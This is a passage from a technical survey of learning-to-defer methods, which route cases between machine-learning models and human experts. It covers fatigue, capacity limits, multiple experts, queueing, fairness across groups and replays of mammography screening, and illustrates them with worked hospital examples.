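Her accuracy starts at w₀, rises to w_peak as she warms up over n₁ cases, and then declines towards w_base, with half of the decline complete at n₂. The constant k sets how steep the decline is. In one of the paper's examples, a session of 200 cases, her accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% after 10 cases and then declines towards 70%. With n₂ at 75 and k at 0.1, it is 98% after 50 cases, 85% after 75 and 72% after 100.

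The method, called FALCON, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries sequences of decisions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The reward is 1 for each correct final answer. Its inputs are the current image and the number of cases it has already deferred. The designer sets upper and lower limits on human work, and training adds a penalty that grows for as long as the system stays outside them. During training, the researchers drew new values for the fatigue curve in every session so that the system would work with many different people. It has no information about whether a particular person's answers are right, so it cannot detect when someone tires unusually early.

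In tests on four image datasets, FALCON had higher system accuracy, averaged over all levels of coverage, than four methods that ignore fatigue. Its lead over the best of them was 3.0 points on CIFAR-100 and between 0.9 and 1.5 on the others. The lead on CIFAR-100 was larger when people tired faster. When the researchers trained every method for a specific fatigue pattern, FALCON was ahead by 0.8 points with a human who stayed accurate, 3.8 with ordinary fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. With the human who stayed accurate, sharing the work was no more accurate than using the human or the model alone, whichever was better.

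All the humans in these tests were simulated, even in the paper's "Real-world Human Studies" section. For that section, Zhang and colleagues generated answers about colon tissue that followed a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON did best there too. The simulated humans' mistakes were unrelated to the images, so a tired human was as likely to miss an obvious case as a subtle one.

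FALCON treats every case as equally tiring, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some take more effort than others. Deferral is likely to make the resulting error worse, because the cases a model defers are often the difficult ones. A hundred deferred scans may tire a radiologist more than the hundred ordinary scans used to estimate her fatigue curve. FALCON also assumes that she does not recover during a session and that only deferred cases tire her. Both assumptions are doubtful for a doctor who takes breaks and sees other patients.

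## How are cases shared among people with limited time?

When people have time for only some of the cases, each place should go to the case where a person would improve most on the model. Suppose the hospital's radiologist can read only 50 of the 100 unusual scans that the best rule would send her. Her **capacity**, the number of cases she can answer in the time available, is then smaller than the number worth deferring. The expected gain from deferring a case is

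g(x) = a(x) − max pₖ(x),

her chance of being right minus the model's. It is 0.12 on unusual scans, −0.02 on ambiguous ones and −0.03 on routine ones. The hospital can rank the scans by this gain and defer from the top until it runs out of places or the gain falls to zero. No other use of the places does better, because replacing a deferred scan with a lower-ranked one can only reduce the expected total. With 50 places, the system gets 686 + 140 + 46 + 40 = 912 scans right.

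Ranking scans by the model's confidence would fill all 50 places with ambiguous scans. The system would then get 905 right, one fewer than the model gets alone.

### The price of a place

Ranking requires all the cases at once, but most workplaces receive them one at a time. An equivalent rule handles each case separately by charging a price v for every deferral. The system then maximizes the sum of g(x) − v over the cases it defers, so it defers a case when

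a(x) − max pₖ(x) > v.

The hospital sets v so that the number of deferrals matches the radiologist's capacity, and cases whose gain is exactly v fill any remaining places. This threshold works like the consultation cost c introduced earlier, but it reflects how scarce readings are rather than what each one costs.

In the earlier variant of the hospital example, the gain needed to justify deferring a scan rises. On the 100 ambiguous scans that show signs of surgery, the gain from deferring is 0.15 per scan.

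| Places | Scans the human reads | Price, v | Scans the system gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 or more | 100 surgery, 100 unusual | 0 | 933 |
| 150 | 100 surgery, 50 unusual | 0.12 | 927 |
| 50 | 50 surgery | 0.15 | 913.5 |

The price is also the number of extra correct answers gained if people had time for one more case, so a manager can compare it with the cost of hiring.

If some cases take longer than others, the ranking should use the gain per minute. If a surgery scan takes six minutes and an unusual scan four, the gains are 0.025 and 0.03 per minute, so the unusual scans should go first.

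If the penalty for sending a case to a person is based on last month's scans, it will be too low on some days and too high on others. Alves and colleagues point out that a workload balanced over a month can still be uneven from day to day, so they set capacity separately for each batch of cases, such as a day's work.

### Choosing among several experts

With several experts and no limits on their time, the system should give each case to whoever is most likely to be right. If aⱼ(x) is expert j's chance of being right, the system defers to the expert with the highest aⱼ(x) if that value is at least max pₖ(x).

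Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, extended both of the main single-expert losses to learn this rule. They also proved that an earlier method, which learned a weight for each member of the team, was not consistent. Their softmax version has one output for each of the K labels and one for each of the J experts. Its loss is

−log s_y − Σⱼ 1{mⱼ = y} · log dⱼ,

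where mⱼ is expert j's answer and dⱼ is the output for deferring to that expert. Every expert who was right on a past case adds a term. At the optimum, the outputs are the label probabilities and the experts' accuracies, all divided by 1 + Σⱼ aⱼ(x).

If three doctors are right on 92%, 90% and 88% of unusual scans, the denominator is 1 + 2.70 = 3.70. The doctors' outputs are then 0.249, 0.243 and 0.238, and the two labels' outputs are 0.216 and 0.054. The system estimates a doctor's accuracy by dividing her output by 1 minus the sum of all the doctors' outputs, so an error in one doctor's output distorts the estimates for the others. If the second doctor's output were 0.02 too high and the labels' combined output 0.02 too low, the first doctor's estimated accuracy would rise from 92% to 99%, even though her own output was correct.

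The one-vs-all version avoids this by treating each expert as a separate yes-or-no question. Verma and colleagues proved that both versions are consistent. According to Mao and colleagues, neither has realizable consistency, so a limited model may miss an error-free solution. Their own family of losses has realizable consistency for two or more experts, but the proof doesn't cover the logarithm, which the single-expert loss L_RS uses.

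### Why more experts can make the system worse

Adding an expert can make training worse in practice, even though it can't lower the best accuracy the system could reach, since the system can ignore that expert. The denominator 1 + Σⱼ aⱼ(x) grows with every expert, which brings the label outputs closer together. On an unusual scan, the outputs for the two labels are 0.31 apart with one doctor and 0.16 apart with the three above. With eight doctors who are each right 90% of the time, they are only 0.07 apart, so a small error in training can put the wrong label first. This underfitting appeared with one expert when there was a penalty for consultations, but with several experts it appears even without a penalty.

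*When More Experts Hurt* shows the problem on ImageNet with simulated dog experts. Each expert was 85% accurate on five breeds and 75% on other dogs, and guessed on everything else. As the number of experts rose from 4 to 20, system error rose from 42.7% to 48.0% with the softmax loss and from 45.8% to 66.6% with the one-vs-all loss, so using one-vs-all did not prevent underfitting.

If the best expert for each case were known, the system could train against that expert alone and keep the denominator below 2. Using the expert that the network currently ranks first instead would make the loss jump whenever the top rank passes from an expert who was right on a training case to one who was wrong, and gradient descent works poorly when the loss jumps.

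For each training case, the paper's remedy, PiCCE, uses only the experts who were right and rewards the one with the highest output. The denominator becomes 1 plus the probability that at least one expert is right, so it never exceeds 2. In the dog experiment, system error with 20 experts fell to 41.3% for the softmax loss and 42.3% for one-vs-all.

The paper also ran a test with recorded human answers on the mouse bone images that Nguyen and colleagues used. When the number of annotators rose from two to eight, error rose from 15.2% to 16.7% under the ordinary softmax loss and fell from 15.2% to 13.4% under PiCCE. The model also handled 61% of the images under PiCCE, compared with 44% under the softmax loss. These figures are averages of three runs.

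The proof of PiCCE's guarantee assumes that adding the best expert to any group of others raises the chance that someone is right by more than adding anyone else would. This may not hold among colleagues with similar training. Suppose the best doctor catches everything a colleague catches and only a little more, while a weaker doctor catches everything the colleague misses. Pairing the colleague with the weaker doctor then helps more than pairing the colleague with the best one, so the proof no longer applies. PiCCE may still choose well, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

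### Asking more than one person

A system can also send a case to several experts at once. Verma and colleagues suggest this when extra opinions are easy to get, such as when the system can message all the experts together. They use conformal inference to choose which experts to ask, and how many, for each case. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) presents methods that defer to the top k experts, both for models trained jointly with the deferral rule and for models that stay fixed.

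When doctors have limited time, extra readings of one scan leave less time for first readings of others. In the earlier example, a majority of three doctors with independent errors was right on 98.2% of unusual scans. That is 18.2 points better than the model, a gain of about 6 points per reading, compared with 12 points for a single reading. With 48 readings available, giving one to each of 48 scans adds about 5.8 correct answers, while giving three to each of 16 scans adds about 2.9. The hospital should therefore give every unusual scan one reader before it gives any of them three.

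### Choosing an expert without training a deferral rule

The losses above tie the deferral rule to a particular team, so adding a new expert usually requires retraining. *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) replaces the trained rule with conformal prediction and a table of each expert's past mistakes. As before, the model answers if its conformal set contains only one label. Otherwise, the system picks the expert who best distinguishes the labels in that set. It measures this ability, called segregativity, as the expert's accuracy on past cases where both the correct label and the expert's answer were in the set.

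When a model cannot distinguish pneumonia from fluid on the lungs, the scan goes to the doctor who is most accurate on such scans, even if another doctor is more accurate overall. For example, a doctor who is right on 95% of these scans and 85% of all scans would get it ahead of one who is right on 70% of these scans and 90% of all scans. If the chosen doctor leaves, the hospital deletes her table of accuracy rates and changes nothing else.

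Bary and colleagues tested the method on recorded answers from the CIFAR-10H crowdworkers and from 145 people who had labelled 1,200 ImageNet photographs. The best versions reached 99.57% and 99.40% accuracy, ahead of both the model alone and the most accurate annotator for each image. On CIFAR-10H, the method gave the people it used up to 11 times fewer images each than a rule that always chose the most accurate annotator. Small samples often left several people with equally good records, and choosing among them at random spread the work.

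These are best-case figures because the researchers reported results at whichever error tolerance α gave the highest accuracy, and calculated each person's record from every available answer except the one on the test image. For ImageNet, the people saw distorted photographs while the model saw clean ones.

The method also doesn't account for whether the expert would do better than the model. In the hospital, it would defer the ambiguous scans and leave the unusual ones to the model. With only two labels, any uncertain set contains both, so a doctor's segregativity is the same as their overall accuracy, and every deferred scan would go to the doctor with the highest overall accuracy.

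### How the best person gets overloaded

Alves and colleagues note that an unconstrained rule will also send every case to one expert if that expert is more accurate than the model and every colleague on each one. A slight advantage is enough, because the rule selects the most accurate option regardless of the margin.

Suppose half of the 100 unusual scans show implants and half show rare anatomy. The hospital now has a senior and a junior doctor, each with time for 50 scans.

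| Kind of unusual scan | Model | Senior doctor | Junior doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with implants | 80% | 96% | 94% |
| 50 with rare anatomy | 80% | 88% | 78% |

With no limit on her workload, the senior doctor would read all 100 scans and get 92 right. With a limit, the hospital could send her scans as they arrive until she reaches it, then use the next best option for each remaining scan. If the two kinds of scan arrive evenly mixed, she reads 25 of each, the junior doctor reads the other 25 implant scans, and the model handles the rest. Together they get 89.5 right on average.

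A better plan gives the senior doctor all the scans of rare anatomy and the junior doctor all the scans of implants, for 44 + 47 = 91 correct answers. The senior doctor is also better at implants, but she leads the junior doctor by only 2 points. On rare anatomy, she leads the next best option, the model, by 8 points.

Setting a separate penalty for using each person's time produces this plan. The system picks the expert with the highest aⱼ(x) − vⱼ, where vⱼ is the penalty for expert j, or the model if its confidence is higher still. A penalty of 0.05 for the senior doctor and 0 for the junior one is enough here. Some methods build such a penalty into the loss, but Alves and colleagues object that a penalty fixed during training cannot follow changes in staffing. That is a problem here because the hospital needs to be able to change its limits on the day.

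### Assigning a whole batch at once

The system that Alves and colleagues built, DeCCaF, calculates the plan directly and takes the limits as an input each time. It has three parts. A classifier estimates the probability of each label, and the shared model of the team described earlier estimates each analyst's chance of being right. An assignment program then divides up the batch so as to maximize

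Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · P(the answer to case i is right if j decides),

where j ranges over the analysts and the classifier's possible labels, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if case i goes to option j and 0 otherwise. Every case must go to exactly one option, and each analyst j receives a set number of cases, Hⱼ, or at most that number. If someone takes a day off, the hospital or bank sets that person's Hⱼ to 0 and doesn't have to retrain anything.

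Proving that an assignment is the best possible can take an extremely long time, so the program stops after a fixed time and returns the best one it has found. On the researchers' computer, running the program for longer than 60 seconds brought no significant improvement.

In fraud detection, missing a fraud costs more than a false alarm, so DeCCaF weights each training case by the cost of getting it wrong.

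Alves and colleagues tested the system on synthetic bank account applications, based on anonymised real ones. A separate model flagged suspicious applications, and the classifier shared the alerts with the nine simulated analysts. The analysts' chances of error depended partly on the score that the flagging model gave the application. Each analyst had a record of about 2,900 past answers. The test covered two alert rates and three ratios of the cost of a false alarm to the cost of a missed fraud. The table shows the middle ratio, 0.057.

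| How the alerts are decided | Cost per 100 alerts, fewer alerts | Cost per 100 alerts, more alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Reject every flagged application | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier decides all | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| One-vs-all, next best when someone is full | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

Alves and colleagues report that the cost of errors fell by 8.4% on average, but they don't say what they compared it with. Based on the costs they list for all six scenarios, the average reduction is about 9% relative to one-vs-all and about 25% relative to the classifier alone. DeCCaF was significantly better than one-vs-all in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, which had fewer alerts and the lowest cost for false alarms, it did no better than random assignment.

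DeCCaF differs from one-vs-all in two ways. It models the analysts together rather than separately, and it assigns the whole batch at once rather than filling the preferred analyst's capacity first. Alves and colleagues credit the shared model for the gain. But the two methods were similarly good at predicting which answers would be right, so some of the gain may well come from the assignment program.

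Like each analyst, the classifier had to take about a tenth of the alerts, although a classifier in real use could take any number. The researchers set this quota to test how well the system distinguished between analysts. The cost savings therefore don't show what a bank would save without that quota.

If the system gives the hardest alerts to the most skilled analyst, her error rate rises while her colleagues' rates fall, and a manager who compares those rates will misjudge the analysts' skill. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases and judging performance on those.

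DeCCaF learns the analysts' abilities from past records. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) studies how to learn them during the work, when each person or model has its own long-run capacity limit. These limits are stricter than a single budget for the whole system, under which every case could go to one cheap and accurate model.

### What waiting adds

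Under a daily limit, a reviewer's 100th case counts the same as the first, as long as it is within the limit. But when cases arrive at irregular times, some have to wait even if the reviewer's average workload is well below capacity, because she cannot save idle time from quiet periods for the next rush.

In the simplest textbook model, arrival and review times vary at random, and one reviewer clears an average of 10 cases an hour. If n cases arrive per hour, each spends an average of 1/(10 − n) hours waiting and being reviewed. An extra case also delays other cases.

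| Arrivals per hour | Average time in the system | Delay an extra case causes to others |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| 9 | 1 hour | 9 hours |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 38 hours |

The last column gives the total delay that one extra case adds to all the other cases. This delay grows before the reviewer is full, so the gain required to defer a case should rise before then too. Suppose delaying one case by an hour does as much harm as 0.005 of an error. Counting the extra case's own wait, the harm from a deferral is then about 0.01 of an error at 8 arrivals an hour, 0.05 at 9 and 0.20 at 9.5. Deferring an unusual scan, with its gain of 0.12, is worthwhile at 9 arrivals an hour but not at 9.5.

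### Queues in content moderation

The penalty for sending a case to a human can also change with the current queue. Lykouris and Weng (2024) designed such a rule for social media platforms in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. They cite 2023 figures of 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer.

In their model, the platform keeps or removes each post as soon as it arrives and decides whether to add it to the review queue. The automatic decision stands until a reviewer reaches the post. If that decision is wrong, a harmful post stays visible or a harmless one stays hidden, and the loss grows until people would have stopped looking at the post anyway.

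Platforms often send posts for human review if their expected harm falls between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng object that this ignores how much harm varies among posts of the same type. Suppose half the posts of one type do 1 unit of harm per hour and half do 1 unit of good. Whether the platform keeps or removes them, it loses an average of 0.5 units an hour compared with judging each post correctly. In another type, 20% do 10 units of harm and 80% do 1 unit of good. The average harm is 1.2, so the platform removes these posts and loses an average of 0.8 units an hour by hiding the good ones. Reviewing the second type therefore prevents more loss, although its average harm is further from the borderline between keeping and removing.

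The rule multiplies this hourly loss by the number of hours people will view the post and by a fixed weight. It sends the post for review if the result exceeds the number of posts of the same type already waiting. If people view both types for 24 hours and the weight is 0.5, the rule sends posts of the first type for review while fewer than 6 are waiting, and posts of the second type while fewer than 10 are waiting. When a reviewer is free, the system picks a post from the type with the most posts waiting, after adjusting for how long each type takes to review.

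Lykouris and Weng compared the rule with an idealised schedule that has the same limited capacity but reviews every admitted post without delay. They proved that the rule's average excess loss grows at most with the square root of the posts' lifetime, so the bound rises tenfold if posts stay relevant for 100 times longer. With fully automatic or fully human moderation, the excess can grow in proportion to the lifetime, so it could rise a hundredfold. They also report that the rule performed substantially better in simulations than rules that ignore congestion.

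The platform does not know at first how harmful each type of post is, and it learns only from the posts that people review. Admitting posts only because they might be harmful is not enough, since this ignores what the system could learn from their labels about later posts. A second version of the rule therefore admits some posts mainly for their labels and puts them at the front of the queue. Only one such post can wait at a time, so that learning doesn't use up the reviewers' hours.

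### A threshold that moves with the queue

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply the same idea to language models that answer questions, with a queue of experts behind them. The model comes with a confidence level for each answer, and h is the share of answers at that level that are right. If a wrong answer costs 1, the best rule defers when

h < 1 − M(b),

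where b is the number of questions waiting and M(b) is the cost of adding another. M(b) includes the expert's fee and the expected increase in future waiting costs, so the threshold falls as the queue grows.

In the main experiments, the penalty was 0.25 for each review and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The queue held at most eight questions, and the experts had a 35% chance of clearing one in each round. In the last round, when there are no later questions to delay, the formula gives a threshold of 69% for an empty queue, 35% with four questions waiting and 9% with seven. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would therefore go to an expert if the queue were empty, but straight to the user if four or seven questions were waiting.

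The system must learn h from completed reviews. Here too, an early mistake can last, because the system gets no feedback on the answers it keeps. The method therefore uses a cautiously low estimate of h and defers more until it has enough evidence. Its excess loss compared with a system given h from the start grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of questions. Saketos and colleagues proved that no method can do much better in the worst case.

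The experiments used two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions, with two small language models and 100,000 questions per run. No humans took part; the simulated expert always returned the correct answer. A less cautious version of the method had the lowest excess cost in all six combinations of model and question set. On the medical questions, where the confidence score was a poor guide to accuracy, a rule that treated the score as reliable had 20 to 65 times as much excess cost. Versions that did not track the queue generally did much worse when reviews were slow. Tracking the queue brought no benefit when the expert could answer every question before the next one arrived.

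Both papers assume that the reviewer is always right, regardless of the pace of work, whereas the fatigue model of Zhang and colleagues lets pace affect accuracy. Under this assumption, a review raises the chance of a correct answer by the model's chance of error, which is 0.30 on the hospital's ambiguous scans and 0.20 on its unusual ones. If reading times are equal, a rule based on this assumption would give all 50 of the radiologist's places to ambiguous scans and get 905 right, the same as a rule based on confidence.

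Ranking cases by the gain a(x) − max pₖ(x) instead of the model's chance of error would correct the ranking but make learning harder. Both methods treat the result of each completed review as correct. If the radiologist can be wrong, the hospital needs a biopsy or a second reader to learn how accurate she and the model are, and second readings take places in the same queue.

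## Does routing treat groups of people equally?

Routing can treat groups of people unequally by sending one group's cases to a human more often than another's, by leaving one group with most of the remaining errors, or both. A rule that maximises system accuracy controls neither, because it gives every error the same weight, whoever it affects.

Suppose 200 of the hospital's 1,000 scans come from patients in a minority group. The table splits the model's results between these scans and the other 800. The totals for each kind of scan are the same as before.

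| Scans the model gets right | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 592 of 600 | 94 of 100 |
| Ambiguous | 112 of 160 | 28 of 40 |
| Unusual | 38 of 40 | 42 of 60 |
| All | 742 of 800 (92.8%) | 164 of 200 (82.0%) |
| All except ambiguous | 630 of 640 (98.4%) | 136 of 160 (85.0%) |

With a confidence threshold of 0.75, the model declines the ambiguous scans. Its accuracy rises from 90.6% on all scans to 95.8% on those it still classifies, and it improves for both groups. But the accuracy gap between the groups widens from 10.8 percentage points to 13.4. Minority patients accounted for 36 of the model's 94 errors before, and they account for 24 of the remaining 34.

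Coverage is 80% in both groups, so comparing how often the model declines each group's scans would not reveal a problem. The problem is that the model assigns 80% confidence to all the unusual scans but is right on 95% of the majority's and 70% of the minority's. If the hospital calibrated the scores within each group, the minority's unusual scans would also fall below the threshold. The model's accuracy on the minority scans it answers would rise to 94%, but it would answer only half of that group's scans.

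*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that coverage is equal at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of the group. Equal coverage at one threshold can be a coincidence. With the original scores, raising the hospital's threshold to 0.85 would cut coverage to 75% for the majority and 50% for the minority.

### When declining widens the gap

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found gaps of this kind on five datasets of photographs, chest X-rays and text. They chose tasks on which models were known to rely on shortcuts. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in patients without one, including some whom no doctor has diagnosed.

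As the models declined more cases, average accuracy rose on every dataset. On a task that compares pairs of sentences, halving coverage raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. On celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell. On the other three datasets, it rose at some levels of coverage and fell at others.

To explain this, Jones and colleagues gave each case a margin, which is the model's confidence, made negative if its answer is wrong. They scaled confidence to be 0 when the model gives two labels equal probability. Declining to answer removes the cases with margins closest to 0.

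Suppose the margins in one group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model declines every case with confidence below 1. If it was initially right on 60% of the group's cases, its accuracy rises to 68%. If it was right on 40%, its accuracy falls to 32%, because its confident answers are wrong more often than its less confident ones. Jones and colleagues proved that 50% is the dividing line for any symmetric distribution of margins that is left-log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its cumulative distribution is concave below the mean. Bell curves and many other common distributions have this property.

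Declining to answer can also help every group but favour those that were already ahead. The researchers compared each model with a hypothetical one that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chooses which to keep at random, regardless of group. In the hospital, the hypothetical model would be 91.4% accurate on the minority's answered scans at the 0.75 threshold, compared with 85% for the original. The real models were much less accurate on their worst groups than the hypothetical ones.

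A model that is right more than half the time in each group can meet the standard at every threshold only if it starts by declining the worst group's cases more often than the others', by at least the ratio of their error rates. With the hospital's error rates of 18% and 7.25%, the model would have to start by declining minority scans about 2.5 times as often as other scans. Equal coverage therefore conflicts with sharing the benefit fairly when the model starts out less accurate for one group.

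Jones and colleagues addressed this by training the model to reduce the loss of the group with the highest loss. This made accuracy more similar across groups before the model declined any cases. Declining more cases then improved the worst group's accuracy at close to the rate of the random standard, though small gaps remained on two datasets. The method needs group labels for the training data but not for new cases.

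### Whose cases go to the human?

Rules that take the human into account can also defer some kinds of case far more than others. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested a confidence threshold, the confidence baseline and L_RS on chest X-rays with recorded expert readings. Only about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. At 90% coverage, the three methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed-lung X-rays, compared with about 10% of all X-rays. The study compared diagnoses rather than demographic groups, but if such a condition is more common in one population, that population's scans will probably go to humans more often.

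The same researchers asked 226 people to each classify 150 galaxy photographs that L_RS had deferred. People who saw mostly one type of galaxy were less accurate on that type than people who saw a more balanced mix, whichever type it was. This differs from the prevalence effect, in which people miss the rare type. Pesenti and colleagues suggest, based on an exploratory analysis, that participants expected a more even mix and doubted answers that kept repeating. If this explanation is right, people may make worse decisions on the kind of case that a rule defers most.

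### How a fair expert can make the system less fair

In their hate-speech experiment, Mozannar and Sontag measured how often each system flagged harmless tweets as hateful or offensive. They used a language model to identify tweets in African-American English, then compared this false-positive rate between those tweets and the rest. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was right 90% of the time on both groups of tweets. The confidence baseline, which combined the classifier and the expert, was more accurate than either alone but had a gap of 0.449.

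A fair expert can widen the gap because the expert corrects only the mistakes that the rule defers. Suppose each of two dialects has 100 harmless tweets, and the classifier wrongly flags 50 in African-American English and 30 in the other dialect, a gap of 0.20. The rule defers 10 of the mistakes in African-American English, 20 of those in the other dialect, and no other harmless tweets. The expert gets 10% wrong in each dialect. The system now wrongly flags 41 tweets in African-American English (40 that it kept plus 1 from the expert) and 12 in the other dialect, a gap of 0.29. Fewer tweets are wrongly flagged in both dialects, but the gap grows because the classifier was more confident in its mistakes about African-American English, so fewer of them reached the expert.

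Something similar probably happened in the experiment. The expert was wrong on only about a tenth of tweets, so deferral could not have added many false flags to tweets in African-American English. Most of the increase must have come from removing false flags on other tweets.

The opposite happened with a simulated expert who was less accurate on the other tweets. That expert had a gap of 0.084, and combining the expert with the classifier by confidence reduced the gap from the classifier's 0.226 to 0.151. In the example, a rule that accounted for this weakness might defer 20 of the mistakes in African-American English and only 8 of the others. If the expert got 10% of the first group and 25% of the second wrong, the system would wrongly flag 32 tweets in African-American English and 24 of the others, a gap of 0.08. The expert's bias offsets the classifier's, partly because the rule sends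 the expert more tweets in African-American English and partly because the expert makes more mistakes on the others.

Joint training with L_CE had a gap of 0.294 with the fair expert and 0.231 with the second, so it was fairer than the confidence baseline in the first case and less fair in the second. Neither method included anything to control the gap.

### Making the whole system fairer

Since the gap depends on how the parts combine, a fairness requirement has to apply to the system's final decisions. *Predict Responsibly* adds a penalty to the training loss for a system serving groups A and B:

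α · ½ ( |FPR_A − FPR_B| + |FNR_A − FNR_B| ),

where FPR and FNR are the system's false-positive and false-negative rates, whoever made the decision, and α sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a smaller gap. The rule can then defer a group's cases less often if the human is biased against that group.

The paper tested this on predictions of reoffending and of patients' health, using trained classifiers to simulate decision-makers. When the decision-maker was strongly biased, the system learned to defer cases from the two groups at different rates, and it achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than rejection learning. Training requires each person's group label, and a version that sets separate thresholds for each group also needs the label for every new case.

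In another test, without the penalty, the systems with the highest overall accuracy also had the highest accuracy in their worst subgroup. The hate-speech result shows that this does not always hold.

Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, considered teams whose members have different biases. For each case, their system assigns weights to the classifier and each expert and combines their answers. One fair version gives every group equal weight in training, whatever its size. The other, called minimax, minimises the loss of the worst-off group. Keswani and colleagues proved that, with two groups, the minimax solution never has a larger gap in loss between the groups than ordinary training. Both versions need group labels only in training, which helps where policy or privacy rules make the labels unavailable afterwards.

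| | African-American English | Other tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated experts, ordinary training | 97% | 89% |
| Simulated experts, minimax | 97% | 98% |
| Crowdworkers, ordinary training | 83% | 87% |
| Crowdworkers, minimax | 83% | 87% |

The simulated team had 20 experts, each designed to be less accurate on one dialect. The crowdworker results use answers from 170 people, about 10 for each of 1,471 posts. Minimax training nearly closed the gap when the experts were simulated but had no effect with the crowdworkers.

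One reason may be that each crowdworker labelled only 50 to 100 posts, too few to reveal their biases. Of the 170 crowdworkers, 75 were more accurate on posts in African-American English, by an average of 7.1 points, and 92 were more accurate on other posts, by an average of 8.5. But if someone who was 77% accurate on both kinds of post labelled 25 of each, chance alone would produce an average difference of 9 to 10 points. The training method may have had little real bias to correct, or no way to distinguish it from chance.

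Abstention can make a fairness requirement easier to meet. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Schreuder and Chzhen that a classifier cannot always achieve equal error rates across groups if it has to decide every case. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) adjusts a trained model to give favourable labels to each group at the same rate, while controlling how many cases it rejects. Its experiments suggest that rejecting a small share of cases can avoid the usual loss of accuracy. But the equal-rate requirement covers only the cases the model decides, so a human who decides the rejected cases could bring the disparity back.

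*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* notes that researchers usually check fairness only for broad groups, although abstaining when a model's confidence is low particularly affects small subgroups. For example, a hospital might find no gap between men and women, or between younger and older patients, and still have one for older women. The paper proposes deciding cases in small subgroups consistently with the larger groups they belong to, instead of abstaining.

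*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) presents a method that routes scans without needing to know the patient's group. It also points out that fairness benchmarks for medical imaging leave out deferral, and that benchmarks for human-AI collaboration don't measure fairness. A hospital that used the first kind of benchmark to choose a model and the second to choose a deferral rule would still not know how fair the combination was.

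### Is being sent to a human a benefit or a burden?

Equal coverage is a sensible goal only if deferral helps or harms people. Deferral can help when the human has information the model lacks or can notice an error. Keswani and colleagues cite a study of a child-maltreatment hotline in which staff often recognised that a risk score was wrong. Deferral can harm people when it brings delay, extra scrutiny or a biased decision. In Green and Chen's experiment with a decision aid, participants rated Black defendants as higher risk than the model did, and people who decide deferred cases could have the same bias.

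*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a decision aid that shows the model's prediction only when the model is confident. Models are often less certain about under-represented groups, so the aid would hide predictions for these groups more often. Whether that harms them depends on how good the hidden predictions were.

Patterns of deferral could also leak demographic information, as *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* warns in the case of a loan system. If a lender refers one group's applications to staff much more often than others', anyone who learns that an application was referred has a clue to the applicant's group.

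In the hospital, the rule that defers all 100 unusual scans sends the radiologist 30% of the minority's scans and 5% of the majority's. If she is right on 92% of unusual scans in both groups, system accuracy becomes 88.6% for the minority and 92.6% for the majority, and the gap shrinks from 10.8 points to 4.0. Minority patients wait for the radiologist more often, but she is 22 points more accurate than the model on their deferred scans. The 40 majority patients with unusual scans also wait, although she is 3 points less accurate than the model on theirs. The hospital would see these effects only if it checked deferral results separately for each group.

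## How well does routing work in hospitals and other workplaces?

In a large Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, routing mammograms by a model's risk score reduced the number of readings by radiologists by 44%, and the radiologists found more cancers. Each mammogram was still read by at least one radiologist. Unlike learning to defer, the routing rule did not estimate whether a radiologist would do better than the model on a particular image. Researchers have used old records to test rules that do make this estimate, but such tests are weaker evidence than a trial of how the rules would work in a clinic.

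Many European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. Screening finds cancer in about 6 of every 1,000 women, so missed cancers barely affect overall accuracy. Studies therefore report **sensitivity**, the share of cancers that screening finds, and **specificity**, the share of women without cancer whom it clears.

### Replaying old mammograms

In a replay, researchers apply a routing rule to cases that people decided in the past and work out what would have happened. They count the model's label for each case the rule assigns to the model, and the radiologist's original decision for each case it defers. This method assumes that radiologists would have read the deferred cases exactly as they did before.

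Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested routing with two cut-offs on past German mammograms. Their model gives each examination a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and labels it normal if the score is below the lower cut-off and suspicious if it is above the upper one. A radiologist decides the cases in between without seeing the model's output. The researchers chose cut-offs at which the model and radiologists together performed well on one set of examinations, then tested them on examinations from two screening sites that had supplied no training data.

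| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Model and radiologist, with two cut-offs | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The model was less accurate than a radiologist overall but more accurate on examinations with extreme scores, so the combination was more accurate than either alone. The model correctly cleared 63% of examinations without a radiologist. With a higher cut-off for normal labels and a slightly lower one for suspicious labels, it cleared 74%, and the combination still improved on the radiologist's sensitivity by 1.8 percentage points and specificity by 1.2.

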